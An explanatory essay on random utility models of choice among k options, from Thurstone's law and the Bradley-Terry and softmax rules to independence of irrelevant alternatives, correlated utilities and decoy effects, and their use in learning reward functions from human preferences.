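# The probability of being the best option: modelling choices among k options and learning reward functions from them

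## Choosing the option with the highest uncertain utility

Discrete choice models are statistical models of how people pick one option from a limited set, such as one film from a list of ten. Psychologists first developed them in the 1920s to measure qualities for which no instrument exists, and economists later used them to forecast demand. Machine-learning researchers now use the same formulas to infer from a person's choices what a computer system should aim for.

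Suppose a person is offered soup, curry or a sandwich for lunch and takes the soup. An observer who wants to know how much the person values each lunch learns that the soup came out ahead, but not by how much, or how the curry compares with the sandwich. Now suppose the person chooses from the same three lunches on a hundred days, taking the soup on 63, the curry on 18 and the sandwich on 19. The observer can now conclude that the person values the curry and the sandwich about equally and the soup more, though not by so much that the others are never chosen. The frequencies carry information about how far apart the values are, but a model is needed to convert them into estimates of those differences.

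### The probability of being the best

Utility is the number that stands for how good an option is to the person choosing. A random utility model gives each option on the menu (the set of k options on offer in one choice) a utility with a random part, and assumes that the person picks the option whose utility comes out highest. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025), a paper on training language models from ranked choices, writes each utility as a mean plus a random shock. In symbols, option i has utility Fᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ, where μᵢ is fixed and εᵢ varies. The probability that the person picks option i is then

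P(i) = P(Fᵢ ≥ Fⱼ for every j on the menu).

This quantity goes by two names. Menet, Hübotter and colleagues (2025) call it the probability of maximality in *LITE*, a paper on computing it quickly, while an earlier method they build on has "probability of optimality" in its name. The names are interchangeable because an option on a menu is optimal exactly when it has the highest utility there.

If the menu listed the same soup twice, both entries would have the same utility and could tie for best, so the probabilities of being best would add up to more than one. Menet and colleagues therefore assume that only one option is best, which holds for Gaussian utilities unless two options are in effect copies of each other.

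### Two options: Thurstone's law

With two options and Gaussian (normally distributed) utilities, the probability has a closed formula. Option 1 wins when the difference D = F₁ − F₂ is positive. The difference of two jointly Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian, with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂² − 2·cov, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two utilities and cov is their covariance. Dividing the mean of D by its standard deviation gives the distance from zero in standard units, and so

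P(1 over 2) = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2·cov) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve, that is, the share of the curve below a given point.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published this relation in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), in a form with the distance between the means on one side. He started from the observation that people who compare the same two things on different occasions do not always give the same answer. He argued that a reader's impression of a specimen of handwriting fluctuates, and that a judgement between two specimens compares two fluctuating impressions.

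He took the covariance to reflect mood and contrast. A reader in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, which makes the impressions positively correlated. Contrast makes the correlation negative, because a fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse. With a gap of 1 between the means and standard deviations of 1, the better specimen wins with probability 0.760 if the impressions are independent, 0.841 if their correlation is 0.5, and 0.718 if it is −0.5. Positive correlation raises the probability because the shared variation cancels out of the comparison, leaving less noise.

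In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, all options have the same standard deviation σ and the correlation is zero, so the formula simplifies to Φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/(√2·σ)). Vojnović and Yun (2017), in *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models*, mistakenly print Φ(x/(2σ)) for this case, where x is the gap between the means. The divisor should be √2·σ, the standard deviation of the difference, because two independent variances of σ² add up to 2σ². Thurstone's own equation for Case V contains the same factor, 1.4142. For a gap of 1 and σ = 1, the misprinted formula gives 0.691 instead of 0.760.

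### How serious is forgery?

Thurstone soon applied the law to opinions. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), he paired each of nineteen offences, including vagrancy and homicide, with every other, giving 171 pairs. He told 266 students at the University of Chicago to underline the offence in each pair that they thought more serious, even if they had to guess. He then tabulated the proportions. For example, 75.4 per cent of the students rated forgery as worse than bootlegging.

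To turn a proportion into a distance, we first find the point on the standard normal curve with that proportion of the area to its left. For 75.4 per cent, the point is 0.687. Under Case V, the distance is 1.4142 times this, so based on that pair alone, forgery is about 0.97 standard deviations above bootlegging.

Thurstone used the evidence from all the pairs to place nineteen offences on a single scale. He first assumed that every comparison was equally noisy, then estimated a separate standard deviation for each offence. From these numbers he could calculate the expected proportion for any pair. Seduction stood at 2.273 with a standard deviation of 0.438, and forgery at 1.562 with 0.613. The gap of 0.711, divided by √(0.438² + 0.613²), is 0.94, for which the law predicts that 83 per cent of the students would call seduction worse; the table shows 82 per cent. Some other predictions missed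 by 6 or 7 percentage points, and a few by 8 or 9.

This tested fit rather than prediction, because the positions had been estimated from the same answers. The fit could still have been poor, since nineteen positions and nineteen standard deviations had to account for 171 proportions, and it did fail for one pair of offences. When asked directly, 56 per cent of the students called homicide worse than rape, but the comparisons with all the other offences put rape higher on the scale. A single scale cannot represent both results. Thurstone thought the data might be unreliable here. With 266 respondents, 56 per cent is about two standard errors from an even split, so chance is a possible explanation but not a convincing one.

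Stone (2000, *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*) gave the same 171 pairs to 260 college students about seventy years later. The old and new scale values correlated at 0.51, and bootlegging, a Prohibition-era offence, was the one clear outlier. Stone found the similarity remarkable, which seems generous, since that correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. Such scale values are specific to the people who made the choices and the time when they made them.

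### Gumbel noise and the Bradley-Terry model

The random part can be Gaussian, but it can also follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. A standard Gumbel variable is below g with probability exp(−e^(−g)). The Gumbel is useful because it lets us calculate the choice probabilities without integrals, though it seems an odd assumption about people's taste in lunches.

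*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) gives a short derivation that starts from utilities Fᵢ = μᵢ + ξᵢ with independent standard Gumbel noise ξᵢ and replaces each Fᵢ with Eᵢ = e^(−Fᵢ). The option with the highest utility then has the lowest Eᵢ. If ξ is standard Gumbel, e^(−ξ) follows the exponential distribution, which describes the waiting time until a random event such as a radioactive decay. Each Eᵢ is therefore also a waiting time, for an event that occurs at rate wᵢ = e^(μᵢ). These events are independent, and the chosen option is the one whose event occurs first.

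For two clocks the race is easy to work out. The probability density for clock 1 to ring at time t is w₁e^(−w₁t), and the probability that clock 2 is still silent then is e^(−w₂t). Multiplying the two and integrating over all t gives w₁/(w₁ + w₂), or

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(μ₁ − μ₂))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians and sports federations have long used to rate competitors from match results. The formula can also be derived from the difference of two independent standard Gumbel variables, which follows the logistic distribution and so has this formula as its cumulative distribution function.

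Gaussian and Gumbel noise give different S-shaped curves for how the probability that one option beats another depends on the gap in their mean utilities. After rescaling, the curves are nearly identical. The table compares Thurstone's Case V with σ = 1 to a Bradley-Terry model in which the gap is multiplied by 1.2.

| Gap between the means | Gaussian: Φ(gap/√2) | Bradley-Terry, gap × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
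| 0.5 | 0.638 | 0.646 |
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.769 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.917 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 0.973 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 0.9975 |

The Gaussian and Bradley-Terry predictions differ by less than one percentage point at every gap. This explains the folklore, mentioned by Vojnović and Yun, that the choice between pairwise models makes little difference to predictions. The relative difference is large in the tails, however. At a gap of 5, the weaker option wins about once in 4,900 comparisons under the Gaussian model and about once in 400 under the Bradley-Terry model. Because the Bradley-Terry model has the heavier tail, an occasional wild choice shifts its estimates less.

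### Three options and more

For a longer menu the reasoning goes one option at a time. Suppose that the utility of option i comes out at some value u. Option i is the best if every rival falls below u. When the utilities are independent, the probability of that is the product of the separate probabilities P(Fⱼ ≤ u). Averaging over the possible values of u, with pᵢ(u) as the probability density of Fᵢ, gives

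P(i) = ∫ pᵢ(u) · ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ P(Fⱼ ≤ u) du.

If the utilities are independent, the probability that an option is best is an integral over one variable, however many options there are. Each additional option adds one factor to the product inside the integral. Without independence, the calculation requires an integral over many dimensions, for which Menet and colleagues, among others, have developed fast approximations.

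Gumbel noise needs no integral at all. The race between two clocks becomes a race between k of them, the same argument goes through, and the winner's probability is its share of the total rate:

P(i) = e^(μᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(μⱼ).

This is the softmax rule, also known as Luce's rule or the logit model. Its Gaussian counterpart is the probit model. According to *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024), the main difference between the two is that the logit model assumes the noise is independent across options, while the probit model allows it to be correlated.

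Suppose three options have mean utilities 1, 0 and 0, each with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. In a choice between the first option and one of the others, the first wins with probability Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.760. When all three are available, the integral gives a probability of about 0.634 for the first and 0.183 for each of the others.

The first option has a 0.634 probability of being the best of the three. It beats the second with probability 0.760, and when it does, its utility is probably high, so its chance of also beating the third rises from 0.760 to about 0.83. Multiplying 0.760 by 0.760 gives only 0.578, which is too low because both comparisons depend on the first option's utility and so are not independent.

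A softmax rule fitted to the same pair turns the win probability of 0.760 into odds of 3.17 to 1, and so a utility gap of ln 3.17 = 1.154. The fitted rule reproduces every pairwise probability in the example exactly, including the even split between the second and third options. For the triple, however, it gives the first option a probability of 3.17/(3.17 + 1 + 1), about 0.613, and each of the others about 0.193. Under the softmax rule, the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Under the Gaussian model, the odds between the first and second options rise from 3.17 to 3.46 when the third is added.

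The two models' predictions for this menu differ by about two percentage points. An observer would need somewhat more than two thousand choices from the menu for a gap of that size to reach two standard errors. Pairwise data could never distinguish the two models, because their predictions for pairs are identical.

### No zero and no unit

Part of the utility scale stays undetermined no matter how many choices an observer collects. Adding 5 to every utility, which makes the means in the example 6, 5 and 5, never changes which option has the highest utility. Vojnović and Yun deal with this by requiring the options' values to sum to zero. Thurstone set his zero at vagrancy, the offence that the students judged least serious, but this does not mean that vagrancy had no seriousness.

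The unit is also arbitrary. Means of 10, 0 and 0 with standard deviations of 10 give the same probabilities as means of 1, 0 and 0 with standard deviations of 1. Because the noise provides the only available scale, the modeller has to fix its size by convention and measure utilities relative to it. The gap of 1 in the Gaussian version of the example and the gap of 1.154 in the softmax version therefore describe the same behaviour in different units.

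This matters when the noise varies between choices. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) considers people who compare two answers from a language model, with a noise level that depends on the question. The probability of preferring one answer is a logistic function of the gap in reward divided by that noise level, so the choices identify only this ratio. If nine people in ten prefer the same answer on one question and six in ten do on another, the gap in reward may be larger on the first question, or the first question may just be easier to judge. A modeller who assumes the same noise for every question adopts the first explanation, although the votes are equally consistent with the second.

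### Where the randomness comes from

The random part of a utility can be interpreted in at least three ways, which lead to different predictions when there is more than one choice to explain.

Thurstone derived his law for a single observer who compares the same things repeatedly. The random part of the utility is noise, drawn again for each choice. On this view, a person who took the soup today might well take the curry tomorrow, even if neither dish has changed.

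His 266 students, however, judged each pair only once, so the proportions in his table mix any wavering within a student with disagreement between students. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) describes a model with only disagreement between people. Each option has a public utility that is the same for everybody and a private utility that differs from person to person, and each person always chooses the option that is best for them. A probability of 0.634 then means that 63.4 per cent of the population prefer the first option.

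Thurstone called the step from one observer to 266 people "a weak point in the argument". He defended it by the good fit of the results, and elsewhere he judged the assumption of a normal distribution safe as long as the group had no odd split in its prejudices. If half the customers of a canteen would always choose the curry over the soup and the other half never would, the curry would get 50 per cent of the pooled choices, the same as in a crowd indifferent between the two. A single average utility for each lunch describes the indifferent crowd well but fails to describe the divided one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) raises the same worry about reward learning of the Bradley-Terry type, which can behave like a hidden social welfare function, a rule for weighing some people's preferences against other people's that nobody chose openly.

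The remaining interpretation is that the uncertainty comes from the observer's ignorance. A person may have fixed utilities and always choose consistently, while the observer does not know what those utilities are. Benavoli and Azzimonti begin their series of models with such consistent preferences. They describe the observer's uncertainty with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. The spread of that distribution reflects only the observer's uncertainty and shrinks as data come in.

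For one choice by one person, all three interpretations can give the same 0.634. Ask for the choice again, from the same menu, and they come apart:

- If each choice draws fresh noise, the two picks are independent, and the probability that the person takes the first option both times is 0.634², about 0.402.
- If the utilities are fixed and merely unknown, the probability is 0.634. Once the first pick is known, the second is a foregone conclusion.
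- If the randomness lies in differences between people, it depends on whom one asks. Two strangers both take the first option with probability 0.402, and one person asked twice does so with probability 0.634.

The same holds when the menu changes. Someone with fixed utilities who chooses the first option out of three is certain to choose it again when only the first and second are available. If the noise is drawn afresh for each choice, the probability is 0.760, regardless of the earlier choice.

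When the same options are offered a hundred times, an observer can estimate the utility gap quite precisely if the noise is fresh each time, but learns nothing after the first choice if the utilities are fixed. Multiplying the probabilities of separate choices, the usual way to combine them, is likewise correct only for fresh noise. If the utilities are fixed but unknown, the observer has to calculate the probability that a single set of utilities explains all the choices together.

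Most practical models contain both kinds of uncertainty. Benavoli and Azzimonti separate them by putting the observer's ignorance into the prior, the distribution the observer starts from, and the noise into the rule that links utility to choice. They also allow for two other sources of inconsistency. A person may be unable to tell two close options apart, or may judge by several conflicting standards.

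### From a likelihood to a reward function

A reward function scores states, actions or outputs, and a learning system learns to maximise the total score. Writing a good reward function by hand is often hard, even for people who can recognise good behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from behaviour or choices, using an assumption about how they depend on the reward.

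Some methods in the field start without probabilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) presents tests, based on a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat, of whether any utility function would make all the observed choices optimal. If one exists, the tests also reconstruct it. With noisy data, a failed test may mean that the chooser does not maximise any utility function or only that the measurements are inaccurate, and judging which is more likely requires additional statistical methods. A random utility model allows for some inconsistency from the outset and quantifies it.

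To build a reward learner from such a model, one first writes down a family of reward functions with adjustable parameters θ. These may be a handful of weights or all the weights of a neural network. For any setting of θ, each option on a menu has a total reward, and that total takes the place of the mean utility μᵢ. The random utility model then supplies the probability of the pick that the person actually made. If each choice has its own fresh noise, multiplying these probabilities over all the choices gives the likelihood of θ, the probability that the model with those parameters assigns to everything observed:

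L(θ) = ∏ₜ P(pick at choice t, given the menu at choice t and θ).

Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the θ that maximises L(θ), in practice by maximising its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes this as the standard pipeline for language models. Human annotators compare pairs of answers, Gumbel noise on the answers' utilities yields the Bradley-Terry formula, and the reward model is the function that minimises the negative log-likelihood of all the annotators' pooled preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that learning from human preferences is ordinary estimation of a choice model whose alternatives are segments of trajectories. A segment is a stretch of states and actions, such as part of a robot's motion.

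Maximum likelihood has a weakness with little data. If a person has chosen the soup every time, the likelihood keeps rising as the soup's utility increases relative to the other options, so no finite estimate maximizes it. Bayesian inference instead multiplies a prior over θ by the likelihood and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one, which gives a distribution over reward functions. Repeated identical choices shift this distribution in one direction without sending it to infinity.

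A learner considers two reward hypotheses, A and B, and initially treats them as equally likely. The three options have returns (total rewards) of 1, 0 and 0 under A, and 0, 1 and 0 under B. The person picks the first option. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, this choice has probability 0.634 under A and 0.183 under B, so the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.634/(0.634 + 0.183), or about 0.776. With the softmax rule from the earlier example, the choice probabilities are 0.613 and 0.193, and the probability of A rises to 0.760.

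The softmax learner would have reached the same 0.760 without the third option, because that option's terms cancel when A and B are compared. But under the Gaussian model, being picked over two options is slightly stronger evidence than being picked over one. A pick of the third option would have left both learners at one half, since it is equally probable under A and B. If the person keeps picking the first option and the noise is drawn independently each time, each pick multiplies the odds in favour of A by 3.46 for the Gaussian learner and 3.17 for the softmax learner. After five picks, the odds are roughly 500 to 1 and 320 to 1.

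## Two buses and a car: why the third option matters

In the example of the two reward hypotheses, a pick from three options changed the softmax learner's beliefs no more than a pick from two would have. The cause is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the property that the odds between two options are the same on every menu that contains both. Duncan Luce proposed it in 1959 as an axiom about choice. If a person picks soup twice as often as curry when those are the only lunches, then under IIA they still pick soup twice as often as curry however many sandwiches are added to the menu.

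The softmax rule implies IIA because the sum in its denominator is the same for every option on a menu. Divide one option's probability by another's and the sum cancels:

P(i) / P(j) = e^(μᵢ) / e^(μⱼ) = e^(μᵢ − μⱼ).

Under softmax, the odds between two options depend only on their own utilities, so IIA holds. Conversely, if IIA holds and no choice probability is zero, the choices follow a softmax rule. Let vᵢ be the odds of choosing option i over a fixed reference option, which can be any of the options. IIA keeps these odds the same for all menus, so the choice probabilities on any menu are proportional to the vᵢ, and softmax with utilities ln vᵢ reproduces them.

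With ten options, there are 1,013 possible menus of two or more, and under IIA nine numbers determine the choice probabilities for all of them. An observer can estimate those numbers from choices on a few menus and then predict choices from menus that nobody has been offered.

### Debreu's records and the painted bus

The economist Gérard Debreu objected to the axiom in a 1960 review of Luce's book. In his example, a listener picks a recording of Debussy's string quartet over a recording of a Beethoven symphony three times in five. The listener also picks the Debussy three times in five over a second recording of the symphony, by the same orchestra under another conductor, and is indifferent between the two conductors. When all three recordings are available, IIA requires choice probabilities in the ratio 3 : 2 : 2, so the listener chooses the Debussy with probability 3/7 and one of the Beethoven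 recordings with probability 4/7. Adding the second Beethoven recording therefore reverses the listener's preference for Debussy over Beethoven.

The version with buses came later, from research on transport, although *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) also credits it to Debreu. In this version, half of a town's commuters drive and half take the bus, and all the buses are red. The bus company then paints half of its buses blue. The timetable stays the same, and no commuter cares about the colour. We would expect half the commuters to keep driving and a quarter to take each colour of bus.

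Under the softmax rule, adding the blue bus reduces the car's share from a half to a third. The odds between the car and the red bus were 1 to 1, and under IIA the new option doesn't change them. The blue bus is as good as the red one, so its odds against the car are also 1 to 1. The three options are therefore equally likely, with a probability of 1/3 each. A planner who trusted this forecast would conclude that painting some of the buses a different colour would cut car use by a third.

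One defence of the softmax rule is that the planner should list the red bus and the blue bus as a single option, "the bus". This works when the buses differ only in colour, but most similar options are not copies. An express bus and a stopping bus on the same road differ in ways that some passengers care about, and two routes through a city may share most of their streets but not all. The modeller needs a way to represent degrees of similarity, because it is wrong to count such a pair as either one option or two unrelated ones.

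### Utilities that vary together

Gaussian utilities can do this through their correlations. Koyejo's Stanford lecture slides, *Human Preference Models*, give this remedy for the softmax rule's failure to account for correlated noise. Whatever raises or lowers a commuter's liking for one bus on a given morning, such as rain at the bus stop or roadworks on the bus lane, mostly does the same for the other bus, while the car's utility varies for other reasons.

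Let C, R and B be the utilities of the car, the red bus and the blue bus. All three have the same mean and a variance of 1. The correlation between R and B is ρ, and C is independent of both. The car is the best option when the differences C − R and C − B are both positive. Each difference has variance 2. Their covariance is 1 + ρ, where the 1 comes from C, which appears in both, and the ρ from the link between the buses. The correlation between the two differences is therefore (1 + ρ)/2. For two Gaussian variables with mean zero and correlation r, the probability that both are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π), and so

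P(car is best) = 1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / (2π).

| Correlation between the buses, ρ | Car | Each bus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.385 | 0.308 |
| 0.8 | 0.428 | 0.286 |
| 0.95 | 0.464 | 0.268 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

If the buses' utilities are uncorrelated, the Gaussian model agrees with the softmax rule and gives each option a probability of 1/3. If they are perfectly correlated, the buses always tie. Splitting their share evenly then gives the common-sense answer for buses that differ only in paint, which is 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus. The car's probability rises with the correlation ρ, even though it always beats the red bus half the time. When it does, it also beats the blue bus with probability 0.667 if ρ is 0, and 0.856 if ρ is 0.8. The second probability is higher because when one bus has low utility, the other usually does too.

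For every ρ below 1, each of the three pairwise probabilities is exactly 1/2, so choices between two options cannot distinguish the rows of the table. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that pairwise choices are not enough to learn the correlations in general. Predicting pairwise choices from three-way choices can also go wrong. Fitting the softmax rule to three-way choices generated with ρ = 0.8 puts the car's utility 0.40 above that of each bus. The fitted rule then predicts that 60 per cent will drive when only the red buses run, but the true figure is 50 per cent.

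The result here depends on the difference in correlation. Suppose the car were correlated with each bus as strongly as the buses are with each other. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, shows that each utility can then be written as an independent part plus a single random quantity that all the options share. This shared quantity, such as a commuter's general good mood, never changes which option comes first, so choice data can't reveal it and the shares go back to one third each.

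Correlation can also arise from pooling different people, even when each person obeys IIA. Suppose half the commuters prefer the car to either bus by odds of 9 to 1, the other half prefer either bus to the car by the same odds, and nobody cares about colour. Across the whole town, the car ties with each bus in a pairwise vote. With all three on offer, the car gets 9/11 of the first group and 1/19 of the second, which averages to 0.435, close to the Gaussian figure for ρ = 0.8. Pooled data can therefore violate IIA even when no individual does, and a modeller needs repeated choices from the same people to tell whether the violation comes from individuals or from pooling.

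### An option on which opinion varies

A difference in variance can produce the same probability of 0.428 that the car gets from the similarity of the buses. For example, three restaurants might have independent Gaussian utilities with equal means and standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1, where the first has an erratic chef and the other two are dependable. In any pair, each restaurant is the better one half the time. Among all three, the first is best with probability 0.428, worst with the same probability by symmetry, and in the middle only 14 per cent of the time.

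The restaurant and bus models predict exactly the same choices, because choices depend only on differences between utilities. For the restaurants, the first option's difference from each of the others has variance 3² + 1² = 10, these two differences have covariance 9, and the difference between the two dependable options has variance 2. For the buses at ρ = 0.8, these values are 2, 1.8 and 0.4, each one fifth of the restaurant value. A common factor only changes the unit of utility, which is arbitrary, so the two models agree on every menu and even on every full ranking of the three options. An observer therefore cannot tell from any number of choices whether two of the options are similar or whether opinion varies on the third. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues state the underlying fact that adding the same value to every utility, even a random one, leaves all choices unchanged. To decide between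 the two explanations, the observer needs other evidence, such as knowing that both buses follow the same timetable.

The softmax rule cannot represent either explanation. It gives every option the same amount of noise, so it will assign the erratic restaurant the same spurious advantage of 0.40 that it assigned the car.

*Leading the Field* (Evans, Rivest and Stark, 2018) works out how far this advantage of variable options extends, starting from the observation that the schools with the highest average test scores are often small. The standard deviation of a school's average is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of pupils, so small schools have more variable averages. Greater variability alone doesn't explain their high ranking, because when two schools have equally able pupils, each has the higher average half the time, whatever their sizes. With three schools, the small one has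 an advantage. If one school has 100 pupils and the other two have 900 each, the standard deviations of their averages are in the ratio 3 : 1 : 1, and the small school has the highest average 42.8 per cent of the time and the lowest equally often.

For independent Gaussian utilities with a common mean, they prove that on any menu of three or more options, an option with a larger standard deviation is more likely to be best. The proof considers a slight increase in one option's standard deviation, which moves its utility further from the mean. This can lift the option past a rival when both are above the mean, or drop it below a rival when both are below the mean. With only two options, these gains and losses cancel. On a longer menu, changing places with a rival matters only if all the other options are lower than both, which happens more often above the mean than below it. The gains are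 therefore larger than the losses.

The general theorem does not need Gaussian utilities. It treats each utility as a common centre plus a deviation that has a size and a direction. (Evans and colleagues award first place to the lowest score. The conditions here are turned round for the highest.) When the options are independent, the theorem requires three things:

- the size of each deviation is independent of its direction;
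- all options have the same probability of deviating upwards, and it is at least one half;
- the sizes are ordered, in the sense that the bolder option is at least as likely as the less bold one to exceed any given size.

Under those conditions, a bolder option is at least as likely to be the best. A more general version also covers dependent options, provided that the dependence is symmetric across options and that, for any two options, the probability that only those two deviate upwards is at least the probability that none does. Some condition on the direction of the deviations is necessary, because if they were all downward, the boldest option would be the least likely to be the best.

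"At least as likely" cannot be strengthened to "more likely" without further assumptions. Suppose the first option's deviations are always larger than the second's, the second's are always larger than the third's, and fair coin flips decide the directions. The first option wins whenever it goes up, which has probability 1/2. The second wins when the first goes down and the second goes up, which has probability 1/4. The third wins when the first two both go down, which also has probability 1/4. The second option is therefore no more likely to win than the third, even though it is bolder.

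The result also depends on the options having a common centre, because a larger spread can make an option with a higher mean less likely to win. By Thurstone's law, an option whose mean is 1 above its rival's wins with probability 0.760 when both standard deviations are 1. If its own standard deviation rises to 3, that probability falls to 0.624.

### Which noise gives Luce's rule

IIA can fail even when the noise is independent and has equal variance. Gaussian noise of this kind violated it mildly in the earlier example with means of 1, 0 and 0. This raises the question of whether any noise other than the Gumbel satisfies IIA exactly.

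For pairs alone the answer is yes. One example is the reversed Gumbel distribution, whose long tail points down. Reversing two independent Gumbel draws only changes the sign of their difference, and since that difference is symmetric about zero, its distribution stays the same. The reversed Gumbel therefore gives the Bradley-Terry formula for every pair, but with three options it gives different choice probabilities from the ordinary Gumbel. Each kind of noise in this table is scaled so that the first option beats either of the others with probability 0.760.

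| Noise | First option best of three |
|---|---|
| Gumbel | 0.613 |
| Gaussian | 0.634 |
| Reversed Gumbel | 0.657 |

Choices between two options don't determine the noise distribution, because they depend only on the distribution of the difference between two noise terms, and many noise distributions give the same distribution of differences. That distribution determines the magnitude of the noise distribution's Fourier transform but not its phase. Choices among three options depend on the joint distribution of two differences, which also determines the phase.

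Yellott turned this into a theorem. Suppose that the random parts of the utilities are independent draws from a single distribution, and that the difference between two draws has a continuous distribution and can take any value. If the resulting model agrees with Luce's rule on all pairs and triples, the noise must be Gumbel, up to a shift and a change of scale. The theorem needs the independence assumption. Adding one shared random quantity to all the utilities changes the noise distribution without changing any choice, so if the noise terms may depend on each other, we cannot identify their distribution from choices.

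In the same paper, Yellott conjectured that two different kinds of noise could never give the same probabilities for all choices among three objects, but in a follow-up he produced a pair of distributions that do. The result for the Gumbel still holds, because his proof covers every distribution whose transform is never zero, including the Gumbel.

Yellott also arrived at the Gumbel through another example that, like the buses, involves duplicate options. A person chooses one drink, either from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, or from k identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should be the same in both cases. Yellott proves that, among models with independent noise for each serving, only the Gumbel guarantees this. The best of k Gumbel draws is also Gumbel, shifted up by ln k, and since all three drinks get the same shift,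 the choice probabilities don't change. With Gaussian noise, an option that beats a single rival with probability 0.760 wins with probability of about 0.805 when there are two servings of each.

The softmax rule handles duplication perfectly when every option is duplicated, but badly when only one is. Someone who cares more about the second case than the first has to give up independence. If identical servings have identical utilities, both kinds of duplication are handled correctly, whatever the noise.

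### What people do

The bus example shows what people should choose if they don't care about paint. In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky tested what people actually choose, as part of his work on a theory called elimination by aspects. According to that theory, a person facing a complicated choice picks one desirable feature, with a probability that reflects its importance, and rules out every option without it. The person repeats this until one option is left. In the bus example, the first feature belongs either to the car or to both buses, so people choose the car half the time.

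In one of Tversky's tasks, subjects judged patterns of dots that differed only in the number of dots. In others, they chose between gambles or picked the best of several college applicants on a number of criteria. According to Exploring Economics' *The Quirks of Human Decisions*, elimination by aspects gave the best predictions for the complex tasks, while a conventional model of rational choice did better for the dots. This fits the account given so far, because when options differ in only one respect, two of them can share little that the third lacks. Gambles and applicants each have several features, so two of them can share some that the third lacks, as the two buses do.

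Tversky showed that elimination by aspects is equivalent to a random utility model. His results therefore count against IIA and the softmax rule, but not against the idea that people pick the option with the highest uncertain utility.

Laboratory tasks designed to break IIA are weak evidence of how often it fails elsewhere. In *On the Relevance of Irrelevant Alternatives*, Benson, Kumar and Tomkins (2016) tested IIA statistically on a variety of existing datasets and measured how often it was violated. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues cite them as finding that many datasets do not satisfy IIA. A common test is to fit the softmax rule twice, once to choices from the full menu and once to choices within a smaller set of options. If IIA holds, the two sets of estimates differ only by sampling error.

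When the test fails, the usual next step is the nested logit model, which groups similar options into "nests" and lets the Gumbel noise of options in the same nest be correlated. With equal utilities and the two buses in a nest, the car's share is 1/(1 + 2^λ). As λ falls from 1, where the buses' noise is independent, to 0, where it is identical, the car's share rises from 1/3 to 1/2, as in the Gaussian model. The formula needs no integral, but someone has to decide which options belong together. Benson and colleagues note that they knew of no algorithm for finding the right nests from data.

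When a dataset passes a test of IIA, that result deserves less confidence than a failure would. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, prove that any general test with a low worst-case error needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of options. Intuitively, this is because even twenty options form more than a million menus, and the odds could shift on any of them. Testing is much easier if the analyst can say in advance where the violations would be, for instance only in pairs. In practice, the best place to look is on menus that contain similar options, like the two buses.

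### When a worse option helps a better one

Correlated utilities can account for the buses, the records and the erratic restaurant. But in any random utility model, adding an option to a menu can never raise the probability of choosing an option already on it. Choice researchers call this property regularity. Whenever soup is the best of soup, curry and sandwich, it is also the better of soup and curry, so it is chosen from the pair at least as often as from all three. This holds even if the utilities are correlated, have unequal variances or have skewed noise, provided that they do not change with the menu.

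The attraction effect, also known as the decoy effect, violates the assumption that adding an option never increases the share of an existing one. Suppose a shop sells a cheap camera with a poor lens and an expensive one with a good lens, and customers split evenly between them. The shop then adds a third camera that costs even more than the expensive one and has a slightly worse lens. Hardly anyone buys it, yet the expensive camera's share rises to, say, 57 per cent. The decoy is clearly worse than the expensive camera but not clearly worse than the cheap one, so it makes the expensive one look better. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported effects of this kind in 1982.

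The size of the change determines what such an experiment shows. If the decoy takes 10 per cent of sales, the expensive camera 49 and the cheap one 41, the odds between the two original cameras have changed, so IIA has failed. Regularity still holds because neither camera's share rose, and some random utility model could produce those shares. Only a rise above the original 50 per cent, by more than sampling error, is evidence against all random utility models.

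Researchers disagree about whether the effect is common outside the laboratory. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin argued that it depends on presenting products artificially, with every quality written as a number. The effect did not usually appear when people tasted a drink, or saw a photograph of a hotel room instead of a rating. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect also needs certain conditions, including that people can see the decoy is inferior and have no strong preference beforehand, and that failing to find it without those conditions proves little. Brendl and colleagues (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects with Visual Stimuli*, accept that effects with visual material are rare and point out that the existing explanations should apply to both numbers and images. They ask whether the kind of attribute matters, and distinguish attributes that people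 perceive as magnitudes, such as length or brightness, from those they do not, such as shape or position.

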